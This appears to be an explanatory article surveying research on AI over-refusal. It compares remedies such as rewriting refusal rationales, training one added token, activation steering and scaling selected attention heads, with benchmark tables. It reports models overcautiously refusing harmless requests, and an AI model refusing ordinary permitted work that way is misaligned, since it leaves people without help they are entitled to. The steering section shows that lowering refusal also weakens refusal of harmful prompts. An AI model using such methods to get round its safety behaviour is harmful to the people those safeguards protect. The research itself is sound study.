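For every keyword, the model answered least often when the statements had been tied to that word. With 50 prompts per keyword, some of the differences could easily be due to chance, but all five are in the same direction. The result for "money" is partly a general effect, because answers fell by 18 points even when the statements were tied to another word. Since the requests and rationales were otherwise the same, the overall pattern is good evidence that the way refusals are written can make a model more sensitive to particular words.

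This remedy takes little work, because it requires editing the replies but adding no new requests. It can also work without training. When the base model Llama-3.1-8B was given example conversations in its prompt instead, removing the refusal statements from those examples raised the share of safe XSTest prompts it answered from 52% to 81%.

It does complicate measurement, because a model that explains the danger without saying "I can't" would not count as refusing under the definition Zhang and colleagues use. It might also leave fewer output safety tokens for PACT, Wang and colleagues' method, to preserve during later fine-tuning.

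### Training a single token or a single layer

Developers may not want to retrain a finished chat model. In *You Only Need One Single Token to Refine Safety Alignment*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) leave all of the model's weights unchanged and train one extra token, which is placed before the text. The token is a list of numbers that training can set freely, so it doesn't correspond to a word. In one case the list has 4,096 numbers, while the model has billions of weights.

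The same token precedes every prompt, but its effect can vary between prompts. Later positions receive information from the token through attention, and the rest of the prompt can affect how much they receive and how it is processed.

With so few numbers to adjust, the choice of training examples matters a good deal. Yu and colleagues filter the data strictly to remove unclear cases, and use a focal weighting to concentrate on the hard ones. In its usual form, such a weighting multiplies the loss on an example by

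$$(1-p)^{\gamma}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model already gives the right response and $\gamma$ sets how strongly to favour hard cases. With $\gamma$ = 2, an example that the model gets right with probability 0.9 has a weight of 0.01, while one at 0.5 has a weight of 0.25. A plainly worded request for a recipe would then count for little, and the Python question for much more.

Yu and colleagues tested the method on ten datasets and nine models, including models that take images and models that reason step by step. They report a better balance between safety and helpfulness than other methods. The tests are broad, but a better balance does not necessarily mean that the models refused fewer harmless requests while still refusing as many harmful ones.

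In *Just Enough Shifts*, Dabas, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tune only one layer of the model. Their method, ACTOR, uses the model's activations on a variety of prompts to find the components that trigger refusal, then adjusts them.

### Intervening while the model runs

Researchers can also change a model's activations as it reads the prompt, without changing its weights. Zhang and colleagues tried this on Qwen3.5-4B, subtracting their safety direction at the generation boundary on standard benchmarks. They had fixed a dose of −0.5 in advance, then tried doses up to six times that size.

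| Dose | Fall in refusal, harmless Hard-1K prompts | Fall in refusal, harmful Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2.9 points | 0.6 points |
| −3 | 21.5 points | 4.1 points |

The larger dose reduces the odds of refusal almost uniformly, dividing them by about 3.8 on harmless prompts and about 4.1 on harmful ones. It seems to pass the test because the refusal rate falls five times as many percentage points on harmless prompts as on harmful ones, but that gap reflects the different starting rates, 88.6% for harmless prompts and 98.6% for harmful ones. The model followed ordinary instructions as well as before.

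This is expected, because the intervention subtracts the same vector from every prompt. It can make the model less likely to refuse, but it gives the model no new information about which requests are harmful.

Even the smaller dose failed a safety check. The researchers required evidence that any increase in harmfulness on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, was below 0.02, but the upper bound on the increase was 0.024. The data therefore couldn't rule out an increase above the limit, though they don't show that the replies became more harmful.

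#### Adjusting selected attention heads

A more targeted intervention would act only on some prompts and some parts of the network. In *Mitigating LLM Over-Refusal via Dynamic Semantic Routing Calibration* (September 2026), Wang and colleagues look for attention heads that react too strongly to harmless requests. They use pairs of prompts with the same grammar but different target nouns, such as a process in one and a person in the other. Each head gets the score

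$$S_{l,h} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Big(a^{\text{harmless}}_{l,h,m} - a^{\text{harmful}}_{l,h,m}\Big)$$

where $a$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $l$ pays to the target noun from the last position of the prompt, and $M$ is the number of pairs. The heads with the highest scores pay more attention to the noun when it is harmless. The researchers suspect that these heads wrongly connect it to refusal.

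For each new prompt, the method checks whether the model's state at the first reply token resembles a typical refusal. If it does, the method scales down the output of the selected heads. Harmful requests presumably trigger this check too, so distinguishing them from harmless ones must depend largely on which heads are selected. As a further safeguard, the method combines two sets of next-token scores during the rest of the reply.

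The table compares this method with four others. Scores are out of 100, and higher is better, so a higher score on XSTest or OR-Bench means fewer false refusals.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B: XSTest | OR-Bench | Safety | Llama-3-8B: XSTest | OR-Bench | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety fine-tuning | 66 | 34 | 95 | 79 | 59 | 93 |
| Contrastive training (DCR) | 93 | 71 | 94 | 93 | 85 | 91 |
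| Removing a false-refusal direction | 93 | 71 | 93 | 72 | 53 | 91 |
| Steering by predicted harm (SCANS) | 84 | 50 | 94 | 84 | 86 | 88 |
| Adjusting attention heads | 92 | 87 | 92 | 99 | 86 | 90 |

Adjusting the heads raised the OR-Bench score for Qwen2.5-7B to 87, from 34 with ordinary safety fine-tuning, while the safety score fell from 95 to 92. A uniform change with the same effect on OR-Bench would have lowered the safety score to about 59, so the method is selective. Contrastive training did about as well on some of these tests and slightly better on safety. Adjusting the heads also lowered scores on some tests of general ability by a few points.

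The explanation is less well supported than the result. Strengthening the weak attention to nouns in prompts like the Python question didn't solve the problem, so the researchers' explanation depends on what information the selected heads pass on, which attention scores don't measure. The method may also work less well in the newer Qwen3.5 models, where most layers don't use ordinary attention.

### Cost, and words the remedy has not seen

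The remedies differ a good deal in what they require from a developer.

| Remedy | What it changes | Main cost | What the tests used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrasting examples (DeShortcut-Align) | Training data and weights | Writing hundreds of examples, then training on eight large GPUs | Its own paired prompts and three other sets of harmless prompts |
| Rationales without refusal statements | Wording of the refusals in training data | Rewriting 256 replies before fine-tuning | Two sets of harmless prompts and a test of five keywords |
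| One added token | 4,096 numbers | Collecting and filtering examples, then training the token | Ten datasets |
| Steering with one direction | Activations at two positions | Fitting the direction once | Benchmarks whose words mostly played no part in the fit |
| Adjusting attention heads | Output of selected heads | Finding the heads once, and extra computation for each reply | Five sets of harmless prompts |

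A test prompt can be new even if its alarming words appeared in training. If training includes harmless requests about killing a process, a model may learn that "kill" is often acceptable and still overreact to "shoot". The benchmarks used to evaluate contrasting examples and rationales contain new requests, but nobody kept a set of alarming words out of training to test whether the improvement extended to them.

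In the keyword experiment, tying refusal statements to one word had little effect on harmless requests containing the other keywords, apart from those about money. If the links between words and refusal are that specific, a developer might have to weaken them one at a time. But contrasting examples built around random tokens gave most of the benefit of carefully chosen ones, which suggests that a model can also learn to tell harmless requests from harmful ones more generally.
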